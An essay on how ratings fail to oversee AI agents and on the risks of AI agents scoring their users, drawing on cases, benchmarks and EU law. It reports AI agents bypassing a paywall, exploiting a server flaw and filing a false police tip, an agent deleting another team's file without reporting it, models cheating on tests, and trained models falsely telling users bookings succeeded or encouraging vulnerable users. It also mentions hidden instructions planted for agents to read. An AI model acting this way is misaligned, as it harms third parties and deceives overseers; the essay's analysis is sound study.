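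Ride-hailing has the same gap. A passenger who is late for a flight and a driver who speeds to the airport may both be delighted with the ride, but the pedestrians they frighten can't rate it. Two-sided ratings reveal conflicts between the two parties, but not harm that both are happy with. Ratings from satisfied agents therefore won't identify users who ask for such harm, and detecting those users requires a separate method.

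The third party can also suffer when nobody intends any harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, or got around limits on its access. In most of these cases, Claude could not complete the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which the company calls persistence. A user who sees only the finished task may regard this persistence as diligence.

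On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders to indicate that it might have information about one of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Judged by that instruction alone, the model succeeded, because it found a form and filled it in.

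The police could not have complained, because they didn't know about the tip. Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the submission. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Anthropic says the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off web access in all its internal tests.

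In another case, the user gained directly at Georgia's expense. The state sells access to a dashboard of vote counts, and Claude requested a token that let it query the data without paying. Kanchwala notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that the counts were aggregate figures and that Claude neither read nor changed voters' records. A customer who had asked for these numbers would have got them for free and had good reason to rate the agent highly.

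### Overseeing a car with no driver

Waymo's driverless cars are AI systems that already operate among people who never agreed to deal with them. Passengers who book one through Uber can rate the ride, but the rating doesn't affect any driver's average. The ratings may help Waymo find dirty seats and awkward drop-off points. Oversight of the driving itself depends on crash data, recalls and regulators.

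In November 2026, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them for a fault it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops.

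Ratings would have been a poor way to find such a problem. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. If a fault frightened passengers in one ride in 100,000, it would affect about five rides a week and lower the average rating by 0.00004 stars. A regulator can act on five incidents without waiting for the average rating to fall.

Crash data don't depend on anyone's opinion, and they cover people outside the car as well as passengers. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. But crash data would have missed the freeway incidents because, by Waymo's account, nobody crashed or got hurt. The highway patrol could see one of the cars misbehave, and the state could restrict them all. An AI agent that sends emails or fills in forms usually has no outside observer like the highway patrol.

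### What tests can find

A test designer can look for behaviour that a satisfied customer would overlook. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public tracker of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating.

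*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The person who had asked for more space got it, and would probably have rated the agent positively.

Cheating rates varied greatly between models. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

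| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A customer choosing between agents would want to know this, but she probably couldn't learn it from ratings. The tracker also covers new models quickly. Gray Swan's newest reports are for models from November 2026, some of which had hardly been in use long enough to gain a reputation.

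These percentages are averages over 25 scenarios, not rates for everyday work, and a different set of scenarios would give different numbers. The test is also small. Each version of a scenario runs five times, so if every scenario had only one version, there would be 125 runs per model. By the rule of 3 / *p*, a perfect record over 125 runs would rule out only cheating rates above about 2.4% on those scenarios. Tests find rare failures by recreating the situations that provoke them, so they miss failures in situations nobody has thought of.

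Records of real work can reveal situations that nobody anticipated, and ratings can help decide which records to read first. But reading records is also fallible. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to check each test agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions for cheating. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss some cases. The reviewer still sees far more than a customer, who gets only the agent's final answer.

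### When the score becomes a training target

A misleading rating can leave a bad agent with a good score. It does more damage if a developer trains the model on the rating, because training can make the agent better at earning ratings it doesn't deserve.

Drivers adapt to ratings too, but slowly, because they get only a limited number of anonymous ones each day. A company that trains a model may have millions of ratings, each attached to the exact reply that earned it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a reward signal scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score doesn't show whether a reply was rated highly because it was true or because it flattered the user, so training can make the model more flattering as well as more truthful.

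In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of the time that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model chatted with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained it on those ratings and repeated the process, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

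In one setting, users asked the model for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book.

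Another setting imitated therapy. Some users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence and gave a thumbs up when they got it. When only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose that 98 users out of 100 approve only of good advice and the other two approve only of bad advice. A model that always advises well gets 98% positive ratings, one that always advises badly gets 2%, and one that tells each user what they want to hear gets 100%. Training for ratings therefore favours telling users what they want to hear. If a model that advised well learned to do this, someone watching the average would see it rise from 98% to 100% and conclude that the model had improved.

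Standard safety tests missed much of this. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. A test without simulated vulnerable users will not trigger behaviour that appears only with such users.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, which improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the model was trained on them. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

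The simulated users followed the researchers' instructions, so the experiments show what a model can learn from such users, but not how common they are in real life. The researchers call their assumptions unrealistic in the setting where users took the model's advice and then rated it, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which models learned to mislead real people evaluating the models' answers.

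### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, OpenAI made a milder version of the same mistake with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI had trained the update with an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with changes involving memory and more recent data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated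 the effects, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI also used ratings to decide whether to release the model. Before launch, it gives a new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they prefer and how much they use it. These users liked the update. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update based on the users' response, which it later called "the wrong call".

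A check is of little use if it measures the same thing that the training maximised. If training has made a model better at pleasing people in the moment, an experiment that tests for that will give a good result, whatever else has changed. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days, partly from user feedback. On Sunday night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' reactions had contributed to the fault and also helped OpenAI discover it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user may enjoy praise for a bad business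 plan but regret it months later.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and block future releases over behavioural problems even when the user experiments looked good. It did not promise to stop training on users' thumbs ratings. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

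### What later evidence adds

By late 2026, outside testers were checking for sycophancy, the fault that OpenAI had missed. Gray Swan's tracker includes a sycophancy benchmark, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%, and one for dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users. A platform could use both to detect whether an agent has earned its ratings by flattering or manipulating users.

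The overselling that Zhang found in 2026 resembles the false booking confirmations of 2024, and it happened in real work with much stronger models. But she did not study how those models were trained, and a model could learn to oversell from many kinds of reward. For example, a programming agent that is rewarded whenever its tests pass can get the reward by deleting a failing test. Imperfect rewards in general have this problem, and user ratings are among the easiest to get by deception.

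InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If the same happens when models learn to cheat for user ratings, training on those ratings could lead to worse behaviour than flattery.

On the other hand, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% on Gray Swan's test suggests that modern training methods don't make frequent cheating inevitable. The failed remedies of 2024 are therefore weak evidence about what a careful developer can achieve now, though they are better evidence that improved benchmark scores don't guarantee a remedy has worked.

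### Keeping ratings out of training

A platform could collect ratings to monitor agents while developers keep them out of training. The GPT-4o case supports this approach, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from OpenAI's trial would have been a more independent check if the company had not also trained on such ratings. But developers have financial reasons to train on them. Williams and colleagues note that user ratings are free, unlike those from paid raters, and that happier users are good for business.

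The rule is also harder to follow than it sounds, because choosing between versions is a form of optimisation too. Suppose an operator never trains on ratings but writes 20 sets of instructions for its agent, tries them all and keeps the one with the highest average rating. Suppose also that helpfulness and flattery vary independently between versions, and each contributes a standard deviation of 0.05 stars to the average ratings. The winner will typically score about 0.13 stars above the average version, with half of that lead coming from flattery. Repeating this every month will push the agent towards flattery, even though the model's weights stay the same.

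When customers choose agents by their scores, the effect is the same as training on those scores, because operators will copy the agents customers choose most, and no rule about training can prevent this.

A platform can limit how much an agent gains from a pleasing manner. It could ask users about facts they can check, such as whether the hotel had their booking, and do so after the stay instead of at the end of the chat. It could also rank agents partly on tests and outcome records, which flattery doesn't affect. In the booking experiment, checking for a confirmation from the airline would have exposed the false claims at once. It would not have shown why other users decided to stay at home, so the platform would also need to examine agents whose customers often give up.

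Developers could similarly use ratings to find conversations worth checking. A person or another model would read the record of a badly rated task, and only a confirmed fault would affect training. Developers should also sample well-rated tasks, because these would include any successful deception. The filter that Williams and colleagues tried was a step in this direction, but any conversation that passed it still counted as a success if the user had liked it. It would be safer not to reward the model for a thumbs up until someone had confirmed that the work was good.

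An independent platform that publishes only average ratings, to protect raters from retaliation, would also keep developers from getting the individual ratings they need for training. But a company that collects ratings of its own model already has them. OpenAI, for example, collects users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT. Outsiders know how it used them in an April 2025 update because the company published an explanation after the update went wrong.

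## An AI agent as the judge of its users

An agent sees every request its users make, how they react to a refusal, and what they try next. It could use this information to rate them, as drivers rate passengers. The score would stay on file after the conversation ended, so it matters what the score records and who can act on it.

### Four things a score could record

A user can abuse the agent, try to misuse it, fail to pay, or give it unclear instructions. Operators have different reasons to care about each of these, and they can often respond without storing a judgment of the user.

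| Conduct | Best evidence | Remedy without a score |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | The messages | End the conversation |
| Attempted misuse | The requests, and what the user did after a refusal | Refuse the request |
| Non-payment | Payment records | Take payment in advance |
| Unclear instructions | How often the agent had to ask what the user meant | Ask |

Operators have the strongest reason to record attempted misuse, because a user whom one agent refuses can try another. They have the weakest reason to record unclear instructions, because the next agent can ask the user what they mean, and low clarity scores would mostly go to people who write in a second language or find writing hard.

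Merging the four kinds of conduct into one score would hide differences that an operator needs to know about. Suppose a platform gives users one to five stars for each kind and shows the average. Omar swears at the agent but otherwise behaves well, so he gets one star for manners and five for everything else. Pia is charming and pays on time, but she wants help with a fraud, so she gets one star for misuse and five for the rest. Both average 4.0, so the operator can't tell from the average which of them wanted help with a fraud.

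Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated the people who hired them separately on communication, pay, fairness in approving or rejecting work, and promptness of payment. Volunteers started this rating system, Turkopticon, in 2008, partly because Amazon had not built one for these requesters, according to Turkopticon's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The *FAQ* says they later began replacing workers' opinions of the pay, given in stars, with a record of hourly pay, because workers in different countries judged the same pay differently. Amazon set Mechanical Turk to close on 30 September 2026.

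*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) illustrates how much detail a single number can lose. The study scored 779 task listings from 0 to 5 by how much workers had to reveal or do to prove that they had finished. The 438 listings that scored 4 or 5 contained 154 different combinations of requirements. One might require a selfie and another a week of repeated checks, so YeckehZaare recommends showing workers a checklist.

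### What AI providers already do

In August 2025 Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its chat apps. It intended this for rare cases of persistent abuse, after Claude had tried several times to redirect the user. Anthropic did this mainly in case models have a welfare of their own, which it considers very uncertain.

The user can't continue that conversation but can start a new one immediately, and the rest of the account works as before. A mistake therefore wastes a few minutes of an innocent user's time. A determined user can also open another chat, so the feature is a poor defence against misuse.

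Providers also suspend the accounts of users who break their rules, which is closer to Uber removing a passenger. A user suspended by mistake can lose her saved work as well as her access.

Under vetted access, a provider reserves a sensitive capability, such as finding security flaws, for customers who have shown who they are and why they need it. This avoids some guesswork about strangers. Suppose a user asks about lethal doses and says she is a nurse. A judge that can't verify this risks helping a poisoner if it believes her and flagging a nurse if it doesn't. Checking her job once works better than trusting or doubting everyone, but it excludes people who have good reasons and no credentials.

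A provider can take any of these measures without a star rating. Each is a decision about a conversation, an account or a capability, and the provider can base each one on different evidence.

### When an agent hires a person

RentAHuman and Human Pages let AI agents hire people for jobs such as photographing a shopfront. These people are workers rather than users, because the agent gives them the task. But the two markets show what happens when software judges people whose income depends on the result.

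On RentAHuman, the agent can decide whether the worker gets paid. According to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026), the worker uploads proof, typically a photo with a time or location attached. The agent checks the proof and, if satisfied, triggers the payment, which the platform has been holding.

It is unclear whether the two sides also rate each other. RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, tells customers to check a worker's verification and proof but doesn't mention ratings in either direction. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) lists what worker profiles included in February 2026, such as skills, hourly rates and verification badges, and doesn't mention ratings either. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* lists no interface for reviews, but it also omits the one for task listings, so this is only weak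 evidence that the site has no reviews.

On Human Pages, an AI agent can give a worker one to five stars and a comment after a completed job, according to Glama's *Human Pages*, a page in a directory of tools for AI agents. The review appears on the worker's profile and affects a score in the search results, which other agents can sort by rating. An agent's own public profile records outcomes, namely how many jobs it has offered, how many were completed and how fast it pays. Glama's page doesn't mention workers giving stars to agents.

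The star ratings on Human Pages may come from the AI agent alone. The platform's instructions require an agent to check with its user before it offers a job, marks a payment or approves the work, but not before it leaves a review.

Agents on Human Pages pay in advance by default. Because only completed jobs can get a review, an agent can't rate a worker who takes the money and disappears, though it may give two stars to one who turns up and takes a blurry photo. The search results do show how many jobs each worker has completed, which would eventually expose someone who never finishes any.

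If the two sides disagree about a job with money in escrow, an arbitrator, which can be another AI agent, decides. It reads the messages and evidence and charges up to 10% of the sum. The agent that offers the job picks the arbitrator beforehand from a list showing each one's record in past disputes. The platform has to approve arbitrators, and the worker can turn down the job, but an arbitrator who often sided with workers might not get much business.

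So far these rules affect few people. YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages on 31 May 2026 and no open ones in August. The rules would matter more in a crowded market. Becher reports that in March RentAHuman had more than 590,000 workers and 11,300 active listings, about 52 workers for each. Agents there could ignore everyone with less than a perfect score and still fill most jobs. Newcomers would also struggle if agents searched as they do on Human Pages, which by default lists the workers with the most completed jobs first. RentHuman, a Russian counterpart, also shows agents each applicant's rating and completed tasks, according to Glama.

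Workers need to know about the agents at least as much as the agents need to know about them. In Mehta and Deshkumar's data, 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed had no worker recorded as hired. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid. RentAHuman's co-founder Patricia Tani told Wired that people would love to have an AI boss and that AI won't yell at them or play office politics. But an AI boss may have other faults. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how an agent sent the Wired reporter Reece Rogers ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated over a delivery job.

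Workers would find it hard to rate AI agents that hire them, because they often can't tell who is hiring them. Of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected, 99 came through software connections, and the platform labelled the poster as human on all of them, though a person may have been behind some. The researchers recommend requiring posters to disclose whether they are agents and preventing them from closing a task without either paying the applicants or formally rejecting them. Both rules would protect a worker on her first job, before there are any ratings.

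### When misuse is rare

Hardly anyone intends misuse, so most of the users that a misuse score flags will be innocent, even if the judge is accurate. Payment records don't have this problem.

Suppose a provider has a million users and 0.1% of them, or 1,000 people, intend misuse. Its AI judge catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags

950 + 9,990 = 10,940 people,

and only about 9% of them are guilty. The judge is right about 99% of all users and wrong about 91% of those it flags.

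Whether the provider should act on the flags depends on what the action would do to the flagged users. About 10.5 innocent users are flagged for each guilty one, so closing every flagged account makes sense only if the benefit of stopping one misuser is more than about 10.5 times the harm of shutting out one innocent user. That could be true when the misuser wants help with a biological weapon, but hardly when the misuse is spam. Asking every flagged user an extra question before a risky task is much easier to justify.

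A detector can look excellent simply because it was tested where misuse is common. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to find abusive listings on RentAHuman, such as one that flags listings offering many places at a low price. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, including all 51 abusive ones and one of the 252 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Nearly every flag was right because abuse was so common, at about a sixth of the listings. If the rules were equally accurate on the provider's million users, they would catch all 1,000 misusers and wrongly flag about 4,000 other people, so only a fifth of the flags would be right. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the listings they tested them on.

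A second opinion can remove most false flags if it is independent. If another judge with the same error rates reviewed all 10,940 flags and made unrelated mistakes, it would confirm about 900 of the guilty and 100 of the innocent, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. If the provider instead asked the same model again, and it repeated 80% of its false alarms because the same phrases misled it, nearly 8,000 innocent people would still be flagged and only 10% of the flags would be right.

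An AI agent's mistakes in rating a user don't average out the way one driver's low rating of a passenger does, because a manner that misleads the agent can mislead it in every conversation the user has.

### How AI judges go wrong

Some of the people a model misjudges may have little in common, while others may belong to the same group. Recent research suggests that a model can develop a prejudice while doing its task, without having learned it from people.

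*AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago had language models play a hiring game that people had played before. The player assigned candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs, then learned whether each hire had worked out. All the candidates were equally likely to succeed in any job. Human players still formed biases, for instance by avoiding doctors from one group after one of them had failed, and the language models were more likely than people to form such biases.

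This can happen by chance. Suppose that everyone succeeds 90% of the time and an agent stops hiring from a group the first time a member fails. The agent has a 10% chance of dropping the group after one hire and a 65% chance of dropping it within ten. It then gets no more evidence about the group, so it never discovers its mistake. A hundred employers who behaved like this would drop the group at different times, so its members could keep finding work, but a hundred agents that shared one record would all drop it at once.

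An agent that judges users gets even less feedback than the players did. When it refuses a request because it seems suspicious, it usually doesn't find out whether the request was innocent.

Models also learn prejudices from their training data. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* describes an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon trained on ten years of its own hiring decisions. The tool learned to mark down applications that contained the word "women's", and Amazon scrapped it before using it on candidates.

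Dialect can have a similar effect. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English and asked for judgments about the writers. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. The newest model tested was GPT-4, so the size of the effect may be different in current models. The finding is still a serious warning about user scores, because an agent can respond to a user's dialect even when it has not been told her race.

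People can also manipulate the agent that judges them. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that anything an agent reads, including a worker's profile or submitted results, can contain hidden instructions. A worker could add a line to his report telling the agent to approve the work and give him five stars. Mehta and Deshkumar found no such attack in their data, so on RentAHuman the risk remains theoretical.

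The same weakness could also lower the scores of innocent users. Suppose a user asks her agent to summarise her email, and a message from a stranger asks for help making explosives. A careless judge reading the whole record might blame her for the request. To avoid this, the judge would have to distinguish what she typed from what the agent found in her inbox. Even that might not be enough, because she might have pasted in someone else's words to ask what they meant.

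An AI judge may instead be too lenient. In the 2025 RepuNet simulations, agents built on language models could gossip about one another's conduct, and they tended to share positive reports. Those agents were judging other agents, and they may behave differently when judging people. But developers also train models to be agreeable, which could make them less likely to give a paying customer a low rating.

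A more lenient judge wouldn't necessarily flag people more fairly. If it flagged half as many people in both groups, it would catch 475 misusers and wrongly flag 4,995 others. Fewer innocent people would be harmed, but still only 9% of the flags would be right, and 525 misusers would go unnoticed.

### The case for keeping a record

Agents sometimes see a danger that nobody else can. JURIST gives a hypothetical example in which a stalker asks an agent to work out someone's daily routine. The agent hires one person to note when somebody leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to see which car is parked outside. Each errand looks harmless to the worker doing it. Only the stalker and the agent know the whole plan, so the agent is in the best position to refuse. The next agent he tries could recognize the danger from a record of the request.

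One RentAHuman listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's data asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them. The poster might have been a stalker, but could also have been trying to deliver court papers or surprise an old friend. A record of the request would be useful if the same account then asked for that person's home address. A score of 2.1 would be much less useful, because the next agent wouldn't know the reason for it.

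Workers need protection from ordinary fraud too. Mehta and Deshkumar found eight listings for opening accounts in bulk, for example with Google, and four for posing as another person at work. Workers who accept such jobs can get into legal trouble without understanding what they are part of. A platform that kept a record of who posted these jobs could stop the same person from posting again.

Other users would benefit as well. If one customer uses a shopping agent to cheat sellers, the sellers may block the agent, which would stop honest customers from using it to buy from them.

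Protecting the AI is a weaker reason to keep a score of users. If models have welfare that abuse can harm, ending the conversation stops the abuse immediately. A lasting record would add protection only against people who return to abuse the model again.

### The case against scoring people

A mistaken user score can cut a person off from more services than a mistaken passenger rating. A person whom Uber removes can still call a taxi. According to the survey cited by Hu and colleagues, most agents depend on three model families, so a ban by the company behind one of them could shut a person out of many products that seem unrelated. If the companies also shared their scores, she could lose access to all three families.

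In the JURIST commentary, a lawyer licensed in Iran describes being subjected to a crude flag. When he signed up for RentAHuman from Iran, the site told him that jobs were not available in his country. It cited no law, and he had not yet applied for anything. He suspects that companies' compliance software blocks far more people than sanctions require. The filter illustrates the danger of attaching a risk to a person instead of to something the person has done, although it was not an AI's judgment and RentAHuman may have had legal reasons for it.

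Judging people also requires information about them, and RentAHuman's listings already contain many requests for it. YeckehZaare found requests for photographs in 37% of the 779 listings and for proof of identity in 31%. Requests for action in the physical world, proof of location or repeated checks appeared in 75% of the 72 listings that a platform had labelled as posted by an agent or bot, compared with 55% of those labelled as posted by a human. The difference is only a lead for further research, because the 72 listings came from 20 account names and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data.

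A user score would need to draw on conversations, which are more private than photographs. People tell AI systems about their debts, illnesses and marriages, often because they would rather not tell anyone they know. A provider that scores these conversations is using them as evidence about the person, for purposes she may not have thought of when she typed.

Some people would respond by asking fewer questions. A woman with a toddler who wants to know whether her medicine is dangerous in large amounts might not ask because she thinks the question looks bad. Suppose that 2% of a million users have an innocent question like this and one in ten of them keeps quiet. Then 2,000 people would go without an answer, twice the number who intend misuse. These shares are invented, and the true ones would be hard to measure because a provider can't count questions that nobody asks.

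Together, these drawbacks outweigh the benefits of a general score for users. The score would be too vague to help an agent decide what to do, and so broad that an error could do real damage. There is a stronger case for remembering specific attempts at serious harm, provided that the record doesn't turn into a general score.

### Flags that are narrow and expire

A flag could record one kind of conduct, restrict only related tasks, expire after a set time, and be open to appeal. If a user appeared to be planning card fraud, the agent might refuse to handle payments for her for 30 days but still help with her tax return and her daughter's homework.

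A milder penalty doesn't make the judge more accurate, so 9,990 innocent people in the earlier example would still be flagged. But each would lose one function for a month instead of an account, and the provider could therefore act on weaker evidence than a ban would require.

Expiry matters because mistakes accumulate. Suppose the provider judges every user once a month, and each innocent user has a fresh 1% chance of a false flag each time. After a year, the share flagged at least once is

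1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%,

or about 113,500 people. If flags were permanent, all of them would still have one. With 30-day flags, it would be about 10,000 at any time.

That calculation assumes the false flags fall on different people each month. If the model keeps misreading the same dialect or medical condition, it will flag the same users again right after their flags expire. Those users need an appeal to someone who won't make the same mistake, and a successful appeal should prevent the same evidence from triggering another flag.

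A provider can afford human review if it does it once. Reviewing all 10,940 flags at ten minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Monthly judging would need about a dozen reviewers, which a company with a million customers could probably afford. A service with a billion users would need 12,000, so it would have to limit human review to flags with serious consequences.

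Human reviewers also make mistakes. YeckehZaare paid two people to score the task listings independently, using a written guide. About 10% of the time, they disagreed about whether a listing belonged in the top two scores. They were judging what was being requested, which is easier than judging what the author intended. A reviewer therefore needs to see the reason for the flag and hear from the user before deciding. The user needs to see the reason too, or she can't explain that the alarming message came from a stranger's email.

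Explaining a flag may also teach someone misusing the agent how to avoid the next one. A provider could limit this by telling flagged users which request caused the flag without revealing how the judge detected it. Innocent users would then know enough to respond, though misusers would still learn something.

If flags last only 30 days, a fraudster can wait for his to expire. He could also open a new account, as a dishonest seller can. Verifying every user's identity would prevent him from returning under a new account, but it would also tie innocent people to mistaken flags and make private questions less private. It is more reasonable to verify identity only for capabilities that could do great harm, as vetted access does, and to accept that some fraudsters will return to the ordinary service. A provider could use a longer limit for proven fraud.

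To prevent retaliation through flags, the team that handles appeals should not answer to whoever is responsible for the agent's ratings.

A provider could test an AI judge before letting it restrict anyone. It could let the judge flag users silently for three months and have people review a random sample of 400 flags. If 9% of all flags were correct, the estimate from the sample would be within about three percentage points of that figure. The provider could also give the judge the same harmless requests written in different dialects, to see whether it flagged some dialects more often. Appeals alone wouldn't provide this information, because many innocent people never appeal and some guilty ones do.

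## Legal limits on scoring people

In the European Union, some of the safeguards that make user scores fairer, such as explanations and appeals, may also be legally required. The law treats scoring users very differently from scoring AI agents. An AI agent has no right to privacy, so people can publish a score for it much as they can review a product.

The legal limits on rating agents mostly protect customers and competitors. American regulators can seek penalties from companies that buy fake reviews. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 also voids standard contract terms that forbid honest reviews, so an operator can't use its terms of service to silence unhappy users. Privacy law becomes relevant when an agent's score is also information about a person, as when someone runs a bookkeeping agent under their own name.

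A score for a user is information about a person from the start, and several laws restrict what companies can do with it.

### The European ban on social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act bans certain AI systems that score people. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

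The ban applies only if a system meets every condition in the table. The middle column summarises guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025.

| Condition | The Commission's reading | An agent that rates users |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system | Private companies count as well as public bodies | Met |
| The system evaluates or classifies people | A number, a ranking or a label is enough, but scores for companies are mostly exempt | Met for individuals |
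| It does so over a certain period of time | A single rating from one specific context should not be enough | Met if the score builds up over many tasks |
| It uses social behaviour or personal characteristics | Behaviour includes paying debts and using a service | Met |
| The score leads to worse treatment | The AI's output must play an important enough part, though a person may also be involved | Met if a low score restricts the user |
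| The treatment is in an unrelated context, or is unjustified or disproportionate | Either is enough | Depends on how the operator uses the score |

The Commission distinguishes social scoring from passengers' star ratings of drivers, because averaging those ratings only combines human opinions and doesn't necessarily involve AI. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that rates its users, since the AI produces the ratings itself. The agent's operator would have to show that the score has a specific, legitimate purpose and fair consequences.

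Suppose a shopping agent records that a customer has repeatedly claimed refunds for goods he kept, and the shop stops giving him automatic refunds. The conduct and the consequence belong to the same service. The Commission accepts fraud checks that use relevant data, and safety profiling by online platforms, as long as the consequences are proportionate. The shop's rule therefore looks lawful. A permanent ban for swearing at the agent could still break the law, which prohibits disproportionate treatment even within one service.

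Suppose the shop passes the customer's score to a life insurer, which charges him more. The Commission gives a similar example of prohibited scoring, in which an insurer obtains unrelated financial information from a bank and an AI system uses it to recommend higher premiums. Scoring can be prohibited even when one organisation produces the score and another uses it.

Sharing a score isn't always illegal, though. Two payment services that exchange records of card fraud are using them for a related purpose. A company can also carry a score from one context into another without sharing it. For example, a general-purpose assistant may discuss a user's illness and also do her shopping. If something she wrote about her illness lowers a score that restricts her shopping, the contexts may well be unrelated.

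The Commission's examples of social scoring don't include an assistant like this. Its guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the ban means. In an inspection, the company has to show that its scoring is legitimate, including where the data came from. A 30-day flag for card fraud would be easier to justify than an overall score of 3.4 stars.

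### When producing a score is itself a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whether or not a company uses AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

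Suspending a user who runs her company's accounts through an agent probably affects her significantly, while an agent ending one conversation hardly does. Many restrictions fall between these, such as a month without payment functions, and it is unclear whether their effects count as significant.

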